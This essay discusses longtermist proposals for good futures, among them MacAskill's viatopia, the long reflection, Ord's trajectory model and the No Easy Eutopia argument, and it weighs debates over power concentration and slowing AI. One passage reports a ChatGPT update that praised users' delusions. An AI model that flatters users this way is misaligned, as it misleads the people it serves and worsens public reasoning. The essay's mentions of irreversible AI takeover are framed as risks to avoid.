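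Gillis's best example of why describing good futures is useful is the future of work. If people want machines to take over only the dull jobs, engineers should build systems that work well alongside humans, but if people would rather not work at all, governments should be preparing something like a universal basic income. The choice between these ideals therefore affects research and law before either is achievable. Even if full automation proved impossible, finding out that people wanted more leisure would be a reason to share existing leisure more evenly.

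This example meets the test that a description should be able to change a decision, but it doesn't show how many people should work on descriptions. Another commenter argues that ideal governance has to be more valuable than other work on AI policy to attract more researchers. Gillis agrees that the next question is whether it is more valuable, and says he only wanted to stop people interested in policy from dismissing the approach as irrelevant.

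## The case for specifying conditions instead of a destination

People who distrust every description of a good future can still ask what would help a society find one. A government that can't tell whether Garden or Expansion is better can prevent wars, protect free speech and keep both futures possible. This indirect strategy takes more work than waiting, because later generations will choose well only if they are still free to choose and have good ways to decide.

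### Earlier versions

Toby Ord and William MacAskill proposed the best-known version, the long reflection. It would begin once humanity had made itself safe, and people would put off large irreversible steps until it was over. Ord compares making humanity safe and then reflecting to designing a constitution. The first step is like writing the protection of humanity's potential into the constitution, and the second fills in the rest.

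Eliezer Yudkowsky had published a more mechanical version in 2004, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He meant it as a goal for the first superintelligent AI, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would act where those predicted wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted, and it would need more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow outcome than to prevent one. Living people would not have to finish reflecting, because the AI would predict where their reflection would lead. But the AI's makers would have to choose a method of prediction, and Ana and Ben might agree under one method but not under another.

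The technologist Eric Drexler's Paretotopia depends on bargaining more than on reflection. Its name refers to a Pareto improvement, the economists' term for a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, credits Drexler with a powerful case that AI could give everyone vastly more of what they want if they work together, and that for most people a secure share of this abundance matters much more than a larger share. Suppose two rival countries have 50 units of wealth each and could produce 100,000 by cooperating. An equal split would make each a thousand times richer. If one tries to dominate instead, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting 90,000 and a 40 per cent chance of a war that leaves both with nothing. The gamble has a higher average, 54,000, but people who would have nearly everything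 they want at 50,000 would be foolish to take it. Drexler's argument is much weaker for anyone who would still want much more at that point.

### MacAskill's viatopia

MacAskill's research organisation, Forethought, published his essay *Viatopia* in January 2026. The name means roughly "by way of this place". MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness may not know where they should end up, but they can climb to higher ground and look around. Proposals for what a viatopia could be include the long reflection and Robert Nozick's framework of voluntary communities.

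A footnote defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The probabilities are the ones a very intelligent and well-informed observer would assign. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, four invented societies would fare as follows.

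| Society | Possible outcomes | Expected value | Viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 60% chance of 90, 40% chance of 10 | 58 | Yes |
| Comfortable | 45 for certain | 45 | No |
| Reckless | 55% chance of 100, 45% chance of extinction (0) | 55 | Yes |
| Divided | 70% chance of 90, 20% chance of 0, 10% chance of −200 | 43 | No |

Reckless qualifies as a viatopia even though it has a 45 per cent chance of extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's emphasis on safety. It would fail MacAskill's alternative definition for people who don't think value comes in amounts. Under that definition, a viatopia very probably leads to a near-best outcome and is very unlikely to lead to an astronomically bad one.

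If MacAskill's other figures are right, our society falls far short on either definition. An 80 per cent chance of survival, followed by a future worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best, gives an expected value of 4 to 8 per cent of the best. Becoming a viatopia would therefore make humanity's prospects at least six times as good.

An "outcome" in this definition is the whole history of a society, including how it got where it is. Someone who thinks a future imposed by even a kind dictator could never be among the best can therefore use the definition and give that future a low score.

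MacAskill contrasts his view with two others. Utopians choose an ideal end state and aim for it, but he thinks any utopia we design today would look abhorrent to our descendants. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time. He admires much about this approach, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once, so people will need a way to decide which to tackle first. A commenter, Simon, asked him for a case in which his approach and protopianism recommend different actions, since protopians also want wealth and safety. One candidate is settling other star systems. It harms nobody yet, so it would not appear on a list of urgent problems, but a society that wants to keep its options open might restrict it.

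MacAskill borrows an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls to describe what a viatopia would contain. Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. Societal primary goods would benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming for. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low catastrophic risk.

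A well-organised tyranny could use all five of these goods to pursue a terrible aim. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that help a society choose its aims well. Such a society should keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments win over time. Its decisions should help people achieve what they value, and its institutions should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He calls the list provisional.

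### Who holds power

David Mathers, another commenter, noticed that the January essay didn't mention the concentration of power or wealth. MacAskill said much more about it in an interview recorded the next month. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) reports that the main open questions about viatopia include how widely to distribute power, whether to share it with AIs and future generations, and when and how to make major decisions.

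MacAskill favours distributing power widely because he thinks any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views, even after reflection. The people who win total power are also unrepresentative of people in general, as Stalin, Hitler and Mao illustrate. A ruler whom nobody dares to contradict also has little reason to reconsider their views.

MacAskill recognises that many people who worry about existential risk take the opposite view, because the risk grows with the number of groups that have access to a dangerous technology. If each group has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 per cent with one group but about 18 per cent with twenty independent groups. Two of his conditions, very low risk and a wide range of possible futures, may therefore call for different distributions of power.

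Some intermediate arrangements might help. *How to make the future better*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, recommends buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee it, and giving citizens superintelligent advisers that could help them protect democracy. MacAskill has also explored a project in which a coalition of democracies builds superintelligence. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition, but that five are unlikely to do so together. If each had an independent 20 per cent chance, the chance of all five becoming authoritarian would be about 1 in 3,000. The true risk would be higher if the same technology made all of them more authoritarian. MacAskill admits that such a project could itself concentrate power. He prefers it to one run by the United States alone, but is unsure whether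 it would be better than private development under regulation.

Simon proposed relying mainly on markets. Under his proposal, governments would prevent any one superintelligence from dominating and tax activities that harm others, and a good future would emerge from people's choices. Ord replied that efficient markets don't necessarily maximise welfare. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, and that could be true of a world in which one person prospers while 8 billion live in misery. Markets can reach much better outcomes after a large enough redistribution, but then most of the improvement often comes from the redistribution. Simon agreed that transfers matter but still thought existing institutions were a sensible place to start.

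### Whether to accelerate or slow down

MacAskill's main example of a choice that protopians can't settle is whether to accelerate AI development, to cure disease and create abundance as soon as possible, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and the ability to coordinate. He doesn't apply his list to this question in the essay, but the question is a good test of how much people can decide using the list.

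| Condition | A reason to accelerate | A reason to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | People become rich sooner | Haste could cause a disaster that destroys wealth |
| Science and technology | Discoveries come sooner | Researchers can understand AI better before relying on it |
| Avoiding war and destructive competition | AI could help governments find and monitor agreements | Governments can reach agreements before the stakes rise |
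| Gains from trade | There is more to trade | Legislatures can decide whether AIs may make contracts |
| Very low catastrophic risk | Defences against pandemics and other threats arrive sooner | Researchers have longer to make AI safe |
| Many possible futures | Delay may let a less scrupulous rival take the lead | People can speed up later but may be unable to undo a takeover |
| Reflection on values | AI advisers could help people think | People have longer to think before they must decide |
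| Debate that better arguments win | AI could expose mistakes and false claims | Companies can first correct AI that flatters its users |
| Decisions that serve what people value | Many people want cures now | New procedures take years to design and test |
| Stability | Countries with good institutions could defend them better | Good institutions have to exist before anyone can protect them |

The conditions about catastrophic risk and possible futures come closest to settling how fast to move. If moving fast creates a serious chance of an irreversible AI takeover and moving slowly avoids it, both conditions give strong reasons to slow down. Popper's advice to avoid mistakes that people can't correct would also favor slowing down, so MacAskill's criticism applies better to Kevin Kelly's version of protopia than to Popper's.

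MacAskill doesn't say how to weigh the items on his list against one another, so two people can accept all of them and still disagree about how fast to go. Abundance and technology are reasons to go faster, but how much they matter depends on whose interests count. Suppose a ten-year slowdown would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 8 per cent. About 60 million people die each year, and suppose faster progress would have saved half of those who die during the delay, or 300 million people. Cutting the risk by 2 percentage points saves an expected 160 million of the 8 billion people now alive, so someone who cares only about them should accelerate unless the slowdown cuts the risk by at least 3.75 points. But if humanity could flourish for another 10,000 years, the delay takes up only 0.1 per cent of that time and raises the chance of having such a future from 90 to 92 per cent, so someone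 who counts future people equally should slow down.

Other conditions depend on how AI is built. The quality of public debate, for example, depends more on the AI's character than on when it arrives. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill recalls an update to ChatGPT that led it to praise even users' delusions. Faster access to an adviser like that would make public debate worse, whereas an adviser that explained the arguments on each side of a dilemma might improve it.

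In February 2026, MacAskill argued for slowing AI development later. He opposed stopping new training runs at that time because he thought the few companies at the frontier were surprisingly sensible, and a pause would let less careful ones catch up. Companies could also keep stockpiling chips during a pause, so progress might be even faster if somebody broke it. He thinks the time to slow down is when AI can do much of the research needed to improve AI. At that point, progress could become dangerously fast, researchers would have the most capable AI assistance, and they could study the systems that come just before the most dangerous ones. He wants governments to agree on a threshold in advance and hold an international convention when AI crosses it.

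None of these claims about companies, chips and the likely course of research follows from the idea of viatopia. Someone with the same list could reject them and support an immediate pause. The facts are also disputed. In a piece for Forethought in October 2026, Avi Parrack argued that the United States has room to slow down because its real advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, not just a lead of a few months. If he is right, the fear that a rival will catch up is a weaker reason to hurry.

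Tristan Katz, replying to MacAskill's essay, thought a "positive vision" was the wrong frame for a transition that people should be trying to delay. He compared it to describing a good nuclear future before the bomb was invented, without warning that the technology should wait. Jonas Hallgren answered that a positive vision makes more sense if nobody can stop the technology, and that people often find it easier to act on a positive goal than on an instruction to stop. A viatopian can accept part of Katz's point, since the vision could include a slowdown.

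### Whether anyone can tell what is on track

If nobody knows what a near-best future is, it seems that nobody can know whether a society is on track for one. Mathers made a similar objection in January. He asked why people should be any better at describing viatopia if they are bad at describing utopia.

One reason to specify conditions, which MacAskill's analogies illustrate, is that some preparations are useful for many destinations, so we can recommend them before choosing one. Suppose there are three possible destinations, only one of which is valuable, and we have a 10 per cent chance of reaching each. A general improvement, such as preventing war, would double each chance to 20 per cent. Devoting everything to one destination would instead raise our chance of reaching it to 35 per cent and cut the chance for each of the others to 5 per cent. That would be better only if we were more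 than 50 per cent confident that we had picked the valuable one.

This answer relies on knowing that the general improvement helps with all three, which requires at least a rough idea of each. Even the teenager's education closes some routes, since someone who might have been a great ballet dancer can lose the chance by starting too late. MacAskill himself started from such an idea in a March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he described imagining a future after AGI that we would feel really good about, then reasoning backwards to find the ways we could miss it. People who describe good futures directly can therefore give those who study conditions candidates to test.

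Mathers is right that people have no special talent for designing intermediate societies, but they can expect to discover some of their mistakes sooner than if they were designing a final one. If citizens' assemblies reward the most confident speakers, people can find out within a few years and change the rules. Nobody can check a society against the definition of viatopia in this way, because nobody can calculate whether its expected value has passed 50 per cent of the best. In practice, people would have to judge a society by conditions like those on MacAskill's list, and revise the list when they find cases where it leads to wrong judgments.

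### Goods that suit some ways of life better

Rawls's critics doubted that primary goods are useful to people whatever they want. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1973 that these goods are more useful to people who want to pursue their own plans than to people who think a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society. For example, money and free choice of occupation help someone who wants to start a business more than someone who wants to live in a close religious community, which may break up if its members become rich and mobile. Adina Schwartz objected the same year that some people think wealth beyond a modest amount makes their lives worse.

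The objection is at least as strong when applied to whole societies. Some people think a good society would be small, poor and close to nature. Others care mainly about preventing suffering, and may see great technological capability as dangerous because it could let people fill other star systems with beings who suffer. For them, two items on MacAskill's list could make the future worse.

One reply is that a rich society can give up its wealth, whereas a poor one can't simply decide to be rich. But abundance may change what people want before they have a chance to refuse it. If a village's young people all leave for the city, those who remain can't restore the old way of life just by turning down the city's money. The reply also doesn't address the concerns of someone who fears what others will do with technology, since she can't give it up on their behalf.

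Rawls first presented primary goods as things that any rational person would want. He later described them as what people need to live as free and equal citizens, and admitted that this rested on a moral ideal. A defender of viatopia could likewise acknowledge that the list favours freedom, reflection and peaceful disagreement. It would still leave room for most ways of life, but someone who believes that scripture has already revealed the best society, and that open debate leads people away from it, would have no reason to accept the list.

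### Keeping the future open

MacAskill wants many futures to remain possible and the institutions that keep them possible to be hard to overturn. In the interview, Rob Wiblin raised the difficulty that being able to lock in institutions would help a good process last but would also make it harder to prevent someone from imposing a final outcome.

MacAskill's answer is "lock-out", which means entrenching a deliberately open-ended process. His model is the United States Constitution, which protects free speech and lets later generations change the law. He also suggests banning the settlement of other star systems before 2100, because the first division of space could be permanent and he doesn't think humanity is ready to make it.

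The Constitution also shows the danger. The framers forbade Congress to ban the import of slaves before 1808, and they protected that rule from amendment until the same year. They had designed an open-ended process and used it to entrench a terrible wrong. The rule at least had an end date, as MacAskill's ban on settlement would. If people must entrench something, they can limit the damage by making it expire unless a later generation renews it. That won't work for every protection, since a ban on slavery should not lapse because a legislature failed to renew it.

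In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson made a broader criticism, calling the long reflection a crazy and bad idea. He argued that ordinary choices about work, family and technology add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would, he thought, take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war or pandemics. He also thought people would get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required broad agreement, a small group that liked it could keep it going forever.

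This is a strong objection to any plan to halt social change while philosophers finish their work. It is weaker against a viatopia that restricts only a few decisions, such as settling other star systems or giving one AI control of every army. Hanson himself allowed that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Someone would still have to enforce the restrictions. A ban on space settlement would fail if one spacefaring country ignored it, and a body strong enough to stop every country might be hard to dissolve later.

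A reader of Forethought's newsletter proposed viatopia "all the way down", meaning that society would never settle finally on how it should live, because a vision that seems excellent to the people who choose it might be a narrow mistake. Whether this would be wise depends partly on what life is like in the meantime. A society worth 60 per cent of the best feasible future could stay open for ever and still meet MacAskill's definition, but one worth 10 per cent would be giving up most of what it could achieve to avoid a mistake.

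### Who would do the reflecting

MacAskill's conditions give later people the chance to reflect, but this helps little if they reflect badly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about AI and philosophy, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they would also disagree about whether a public debate was working. He thinks the vast majority of people lack both the mental capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well, and that AI may make things worse. He also suspects that people often adopt moral views to gain status and are reluctant to admit it. A workable viatopia seems to him to need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, with a result so convincing that everyone accepts it.

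That is probably too demanding. People who disagree about ethics can still recognise a false statistic or a contradiction, and a society that caught more of these would reason better than ours. But such corrections would not settle deeper disagreements. If Ana and Ben agree on every fact and each holds consistent views, someone still has to decide what counts as a good reason for either of them to change their mind.

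Another reader of the newsletter doubted that there is a "we" to do the reflecting. The reader wrote that most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where humanity should go, and that even the more enlightened agree on almost nothing important. This is a fair criticism of plans that require everyone to take part, but it is less of a problem for plans that let people live differently or bargain, as Drexler and Nozick proposed.

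People also disagree about how long reflection would take. MacAskill thinks it might take little calendar time because superintelligent systems could do so much thinking. Stefan Torges writes in the subtitle of *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026) that AI can speed up learning but "cannot speed up becoming". L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests why this distinction could matter. If people change their values partly by raising children, growing old or living under new institutions, they will need decades to find out what they would come to want, however quickly machines can list the arguments.

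The reader who proposed viatopia all the way down also asked whether a safe superintelligence would be much better than humans at answering such questions. Yudkowsky's proposal was an early attempt to hand this work to a superintelligence. MacAskill prefers AI that helps people examine their own values without promoting a particular moral theory, though he would give it a broad concern for others. He told 80,000 Hours that a handful of people at a few companies currently decide what these systems are like. Even if they wanted a superintelligence to do all the reflecting, they would first have to decide which arguments it should accept and what it should do about people who reject its conclusions.

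## How precise the idea of a valuable future has to be

A rough idea of a good future is enough if a wide range of futures would be nearly as good as the best. Almost any rich, free and peaceful society might then be good enough. But if only a few unusual futures come close, a society could follow a sensible idea and still miss most of what it could have achieved. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) compares humanity to an expedition sailing for an uninhabited island. The crew would need a more accurate chart to find a small island than a large one.

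If only a narrow range of futures would be very good, studying what makes a future good is both more important and harder. People without an accurate idea of a good future will nearly always fail to reach one, so there is more to gain from improving that idea, but small errors in it also matter more. Whether later people would agree on which future to aim for is a separate problem. Some useful questions about the long run don't require an idea of a good future.

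### What people can work out without defining value

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve over time. Its height is the value of humanity at each moment, so the area under it is the total value of the future. A utilitarian could take the height to be happiness minus suffering, while someone else could include knowledge, art or equality.

Ord has to assume that value comes in amounts that people can add up, and that each moment contributes to the total independently of the others. The method doesn't work for someone who judges a future by the average welfare of everyone who will ever live, or for someone who thinks a history of steady improvement is better than the same moments in reverse, because the method gives both orders the same total. It also leaves out rights and duties that don't depend on value.

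Suppose humanity has 10,000 years left, and its value per year rises steadily from 1 today to 9 at the end. The average is 5, so the total is 50,000. The table gives an example of each of the four changes Ord considers.

| Change | Example | Calculation | Added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | All progress comes one year sooner | (9 − 1) × 1 year | 8 |
| Speed-up | All progress happens 1% faster | (9 − 5) × 99 years | 396 |
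| Gain | Every year is better by 0.01 | 0.01 × 10,000 years | 100 |
| Enhancement | Every year is better by 1% | 1% × 5 × 10,000 years | 500 |

The advancement replaces a year at today's level with a year at the final level. The speed-up lets humanity get through 10,000 years of progress in about 9,901 years and spend the other 99 at the final level instead of the average one. If humanity had 100,000 years left, with the same starting, average and final levels, the advancement would still add only 8, while the other changes would add ten times as much as they do over 10,000 years.

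These figures depend on humanity's end date staying fixed, as it would if the end came from a dying sun. If a dangerous technology causes the end, faster progress might bring it forward. The advancement would then cause a loss of 1 unit, and the speed-up a loss of 495. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) argues that we know too little about which case applies to rely on the usual argument for advancing progress. He suggests either finding out more or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others.

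He also compares these changes with preventing extinction. Raising the chance of survival from 80 to 81 per cent multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, so it does as much good as a 1.25 per cent enhancement. If the future lasts a million years, most of them at a high level, advancing progress by a year would do about as much good as raising the chance of survival by one part in a million, and the latter seems much easier.

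A change counts in full only if it would not have happened anyway. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who first took it up probably brought progress forward instead of permanently speeding it up. A scientist who makes a discovery usually brings it forward by a few years. Saving a species from extinction is more likely to be a true gain, because nobody can save it later. An enhancement might last if people improved society's values just before they were locked in.

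This helps people compare kinds of change, but they still need to know what the height of the curve measures. Ana and Ben disagree about whether an advancement is good if it leads to digital minds replacing humans, because Ana thinks the final level would be higher than today's and Ben thinks it would be lower. A commenter on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* asks why the trajectory should cover only humanity and not all sentient beings. The answer could change whether an advancement is good. If the suffering of farm animals made today's level −1 instead of 1, skipping a year at that level would be an improvement, even if humanity also ended a year sooner.

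### Surviving and Flourishing

MacAskill's argument for improving the future uses less detail than Ord's curve. He multiplies two quantities, Surviving and Flourishing, to get the expected value of the future. Surviving means avoiding a future of roughly zero value, which Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines as one whose value differs from zero by no more than 0.1 per cent of the best feasible value.

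In MacAskill's example, with Surviving at 0.8 and Flourishing at 0.1, perfecting Flourishing would gain 36 times as much as perfecting Surviving. Other estimates give very different ratios. In the table, 1 is the best feasible value.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from perfect Surviving | Gain from perfect Flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
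| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |

Some readers objected that MacAskill was too optimistic about survival. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he replies that if Flourishing is 10 per cent or less, his argument about scale holds as long as the risk of catastrophe is below 90 per cent. He is right, because there is more to gain from raising Flourishing whenever it is lower than Surviving. But the advantage can be small. With a 70 per cent risk of catastrophe, the ratio of the two potential gains falls from 36 to about 4.

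Forethought adds that the worlds most at risk of catastrophe may also have the least valuable futures if they survive. Suppose our world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and Flourishing of 19 per cent, while a badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and Flourishing of 1 per cent. The average risk is then 20 per cent and the average Flourishing is 10 per cent. But if someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that they have saved a badly run world, so the future they have saved is worth, on average, only 1.9 per cent of the best future, rather than 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the link between risk and mismanagement may be much weaker.

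### What "10 per cent of the best" means

People can define something without being able to describe it, so it can make sense to say that a future would be worth 10 per cent of the best even if, as *Introducing Better Futures* says, we should assume we have almost no idea what the best would look like. Similarly, someone in a forest can sensibly guess that a particular oak is half as tall as the tallest tree there, even if they haven't found that tree.

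Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, as in the definition of viatopia, and use gambles to measure the value of other futures. A future is worth 10 per cent of the best if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "near-best" if it is worth at least 90 per cent of the best and "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 50 per cent. Someone can think a gamble has the better expected outcome and still think it wrong to take, perhaps because it puts other people at risk.

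This defines the percentage but doesn't establish its size. The person in the forest knows roughly how tall trees grow, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how good futures can get. Nobody can consult their intuitions about a gamble without knowing what the prize is like, so people have to rely on general arguments about how value works.

The figure also depends heavily on how good the best feasible future is, which we don't know. If that future were ten times better than MacAskill thought, Flourishing would fall from 10 to 1 per cent and the ratio in his example would rise from 36 to 396, even though the future we should expect would be no worse.

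Some comparisons avoid this problem. *Introducing Better Futures* points out that raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing the whole 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, which would raise the chance of survival from 80 to 100 per cent. Both changes multiply expected value by 1.25, so the best feasible value cancels out. To decide whether one future is a quarter better than another, we can ask whether an 80 per cent chance of the better one, with extinction otherwise, is as good as the worse one for certain. That question is still hard, but we could ask it about two futures we can describe.

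### Flaws that nobody might notice

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their case for a small target by arguing that we live in a moral catastrophe today, meaning a large loss of value, whether or not anyone is to blame. Tens of billions of farm animals live in misery each year. People with other moral views would point to different losses. An opponent of abortion would cite the more than 70 million abortions a year, a socialist would cite extreme inequality, and most religious believers would say that most people follow the wrong faith or none. These people can't all be right, but if any of them is, the world falls far short of what it could be.

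The world may be far from ideal but close to becoming so, just as a person in chronic pain may be close to an ideal life if a cure is on its way. Perhaps wealth and better technology will fix most of the world's faults. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which this has happened. A hundred billion people at a time live happily and do almost anything they want, as long as they don't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer.

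They argue that even this world could lose most of its potential value through choices its inhabitants never regret. On many questions, people with different moral views would see opposite choices as disastrous.

| Question | A choice and an objection to it | The opposite choice and an objection to it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people should there be? | A small, very happy population could have far less total welfare than a larger one | A vast population may have lives too modest to add much value |
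| How should digital minds live? | If humans own them, that may be wrong even if they enjoy their work | If they all get the vote, they could outnumber humans and abandon human values |
| What makes a life good? | Constant bliss could leave out friendship and knowledge | Lives of effort and achievement could use resources that would have produced far more bliss |
| Should people settle other star systems? | Settlement would destroy untouched nature | A permanent nature reserve would leave planets barren that could have supported good lives |

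A society could hedge by doing some of each, but four questions with two answers each have sixteen combinations, so an equal division would devote only about 6 per cent of resources to the right one. The inhabitants might also fail to notice a problem. For example, if they gave little weight to later generations, they might use up resources that could have supported many more people. Someone who discounts value by 2 per cent a year gives a benefit 500 years away about one twenty-thousandth of the weight of the same benefit today.

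We may also underestimate how far off a very good future is, because we get used to improvements. People often think one change would make their lives nearly ideal, then want something else once they have it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that we make the same mistake about society. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that a near-best future is within reach, but it isn't evidence that such a future is far off. People who get used to good things may also underrate how good their lives have become.

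### Multiplying and averaging

A list of possible flaws doesn't show how much each would reduce a future's value. Suppose a future scores 0.5 out of 1 on each of five things that matter, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Its overall value is 0.5 if we average the scores, but about 0.03 if we multiply them. Moorhouse and MacAskill think multiplication may be closer to the truth, because some goods lose most of their worth without others. For example, a future of happy, free clones might fall far short of the ideal, and so might one of happy, varied beings designed to obey.

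When scores multiply, one serious flaw is enough to ruin a future. *No Easy Eutopia* gives the example scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02.

In the essay's toy model, the scores are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five scores, the expected product is about 0.03, and even a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. The same model can show how much the conclusion depends on multiplying the scores. In the table, the best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile.

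| How the five scores combine | Value if every score is 0.5 | Best feasible value | Expected value as a share of the best | Futures worth at least half the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.03 | 0.64 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Fifth root of the product | 0.5 | 0.91 | 44% | 35% |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.92 | 55% | 62% |

Mostly-great futures are very rare if value is the product, but most futures are mostly-great if value is the average. The fifth root of the product ranks futures in the same order as the product does. Two people could therefore agree about which of any two futures is better and still disagree about whether mostly-great futures are rare or common. They would differ only about how much better one future is than another, and so about which gambles are worth taking. Knowing the correct ranking of futures would not be enough to settle how precise the idea of a valuable future has to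 be.

The scores may not be independent either, because how wisely a society makes decisions might raise or lower all five together. If the five scores were always equal, about 13 per cent of futures would be worth at least half as much as the best one, even if value were the product of the scores.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that MacAskill understates what follows from treating a future's value as the product of many factors. With hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only about 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one, and work on Flourishing could be astronomically more important than work on survival. But the number of factors depends partly on how we divide them. If we replace one score for freedom with ten independent scores for different freedoms, we lower the expected value about five-hundredfold without learning anything about the future. Anyone who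 uses the model needs a reason to think the factors are really separate.

A huge gap between the average and the best also doesn't mean that people can close it. If every score is 0.5, raising one of them to 1 doubles the product, however many factors there are. This would increase expected value as much as removing a 50 per cent risk of extinction. The gain would be excellent but not astronomical, and people would need to get only one thing right to achieve it. A partial understanding can therefore still be useful, even though multiplication makes a near-best future harder to reach.

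The same critic objects that scores between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than extinction. This is a serious omission, and allowing negative scores wouldn't fix it. Because the model multiplies scores, a future that scored −0.5 for both happiness and freedom would get a positive overall score of 0.25. The model needs a separate account of bad things such as suffering. MacAskill says his series, published by Forethought, is mainly about making good futures better, though he accepts that preventing vast suffering might be the top priority. In a footnote, he tentatively gives things like suffering between four and ten times as much weight as things like happiness. If suffering were common enough to make the expected future worse than extinction, raising the chance of survival would do harm.

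### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask, without listing possible flaws, what a moral view would have to be like for many futures to be close to the best. They call such a view "easygoing", and call a view "fussy" if it implies that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best. As a rough test, a view is fussy if mostly-great futures have less than a 1 per cent chance of happening when people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes.

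Some views put no upper limit on value. On the most plausible of these, twice the resources can produce twice as much value. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible if little good came of the other galaxies. To come close to what is possible, people would also have to use nearly all those resources well. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses to be far better than almost all the others. They mention a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak support, because people's memories of intensity are unreliable and intense experiences aren't always valuable.

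A view on which value has no limit also favours a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guarantee of the common-sense utopia. Many people would take this uncomfortable implication as a reason to think that value has a limit, so that after a certain point more resources add less and less value.

People who think there is a limit to the value of the whole universe should, in practice, care about scale nearly as much as people who reject any limit. The universe may contain a vast number of other civilisations, and humanity's contribution would then be tiny beside theirs. If there are already a billion flourishing planets, adding two more does almost exactly twice as much good as adding one.

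An easygoing view therefore needs a limit on the difference that humanity makes. Even then, much depends on how it combines good and bad things. Suppose that n solar systems full of good lives are worth n/(n + 1), and that n systems full of bad lives subtract the same amount. One good system is then worth 0.5, halfway to the limit of 1, and 10²² of them are worth almost 1. If humanity settles 10²² systems and just one of them is full of bad lives, the total is slightly less than 0.5, so the future isn't mostly-great even though almost all of it is wonderful.

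This doesn't happen if we subtract the bad systems from the good ones before applying the formula, since the total is then almost 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this view is easygoing, but they find it implausible. A civilisation with a billion good systems and a billion bad ones would score 0, the same as extinction, but one more good system would raise its score to 0.5 and make it mostly-great. If there is no limit on how bad a future can be, the view may also imply that extinction is preferable, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a very good one.

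These are strong objections to particular formulas, but weaker evidence that the target is small, because every view in this debate has implications that most people reject. The easygoing views that survive may be a small proportion of the possible views, but that doesn't make them improbable, since a single view could be more plausible than a hundred others put together.

*No Easy Eutopia* also leaves out some important moral views, because it considers only those that can compare every pair of futures. A footnote describes this as a very substantive assumption, and Isaiah Berlin would reject it. If some excellent futures have no common measure, they may not fit on a single scale from extinction to the best future, and there might be many futures that no other clearly improves on. People would then have more futures to aim for, though they might not be able to say how far short of one of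 these another future fell.

### Uncertainty about which view is right

Someone who can't decide between these views might try to average them. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the difficulty of averaging with three versions of utilitarianism. The first sets no limit on value, the second limits both how good and how bad a future can be, and the third limits only how good it can be.

| Future | No limits | Both limits | Upper limit only |
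|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

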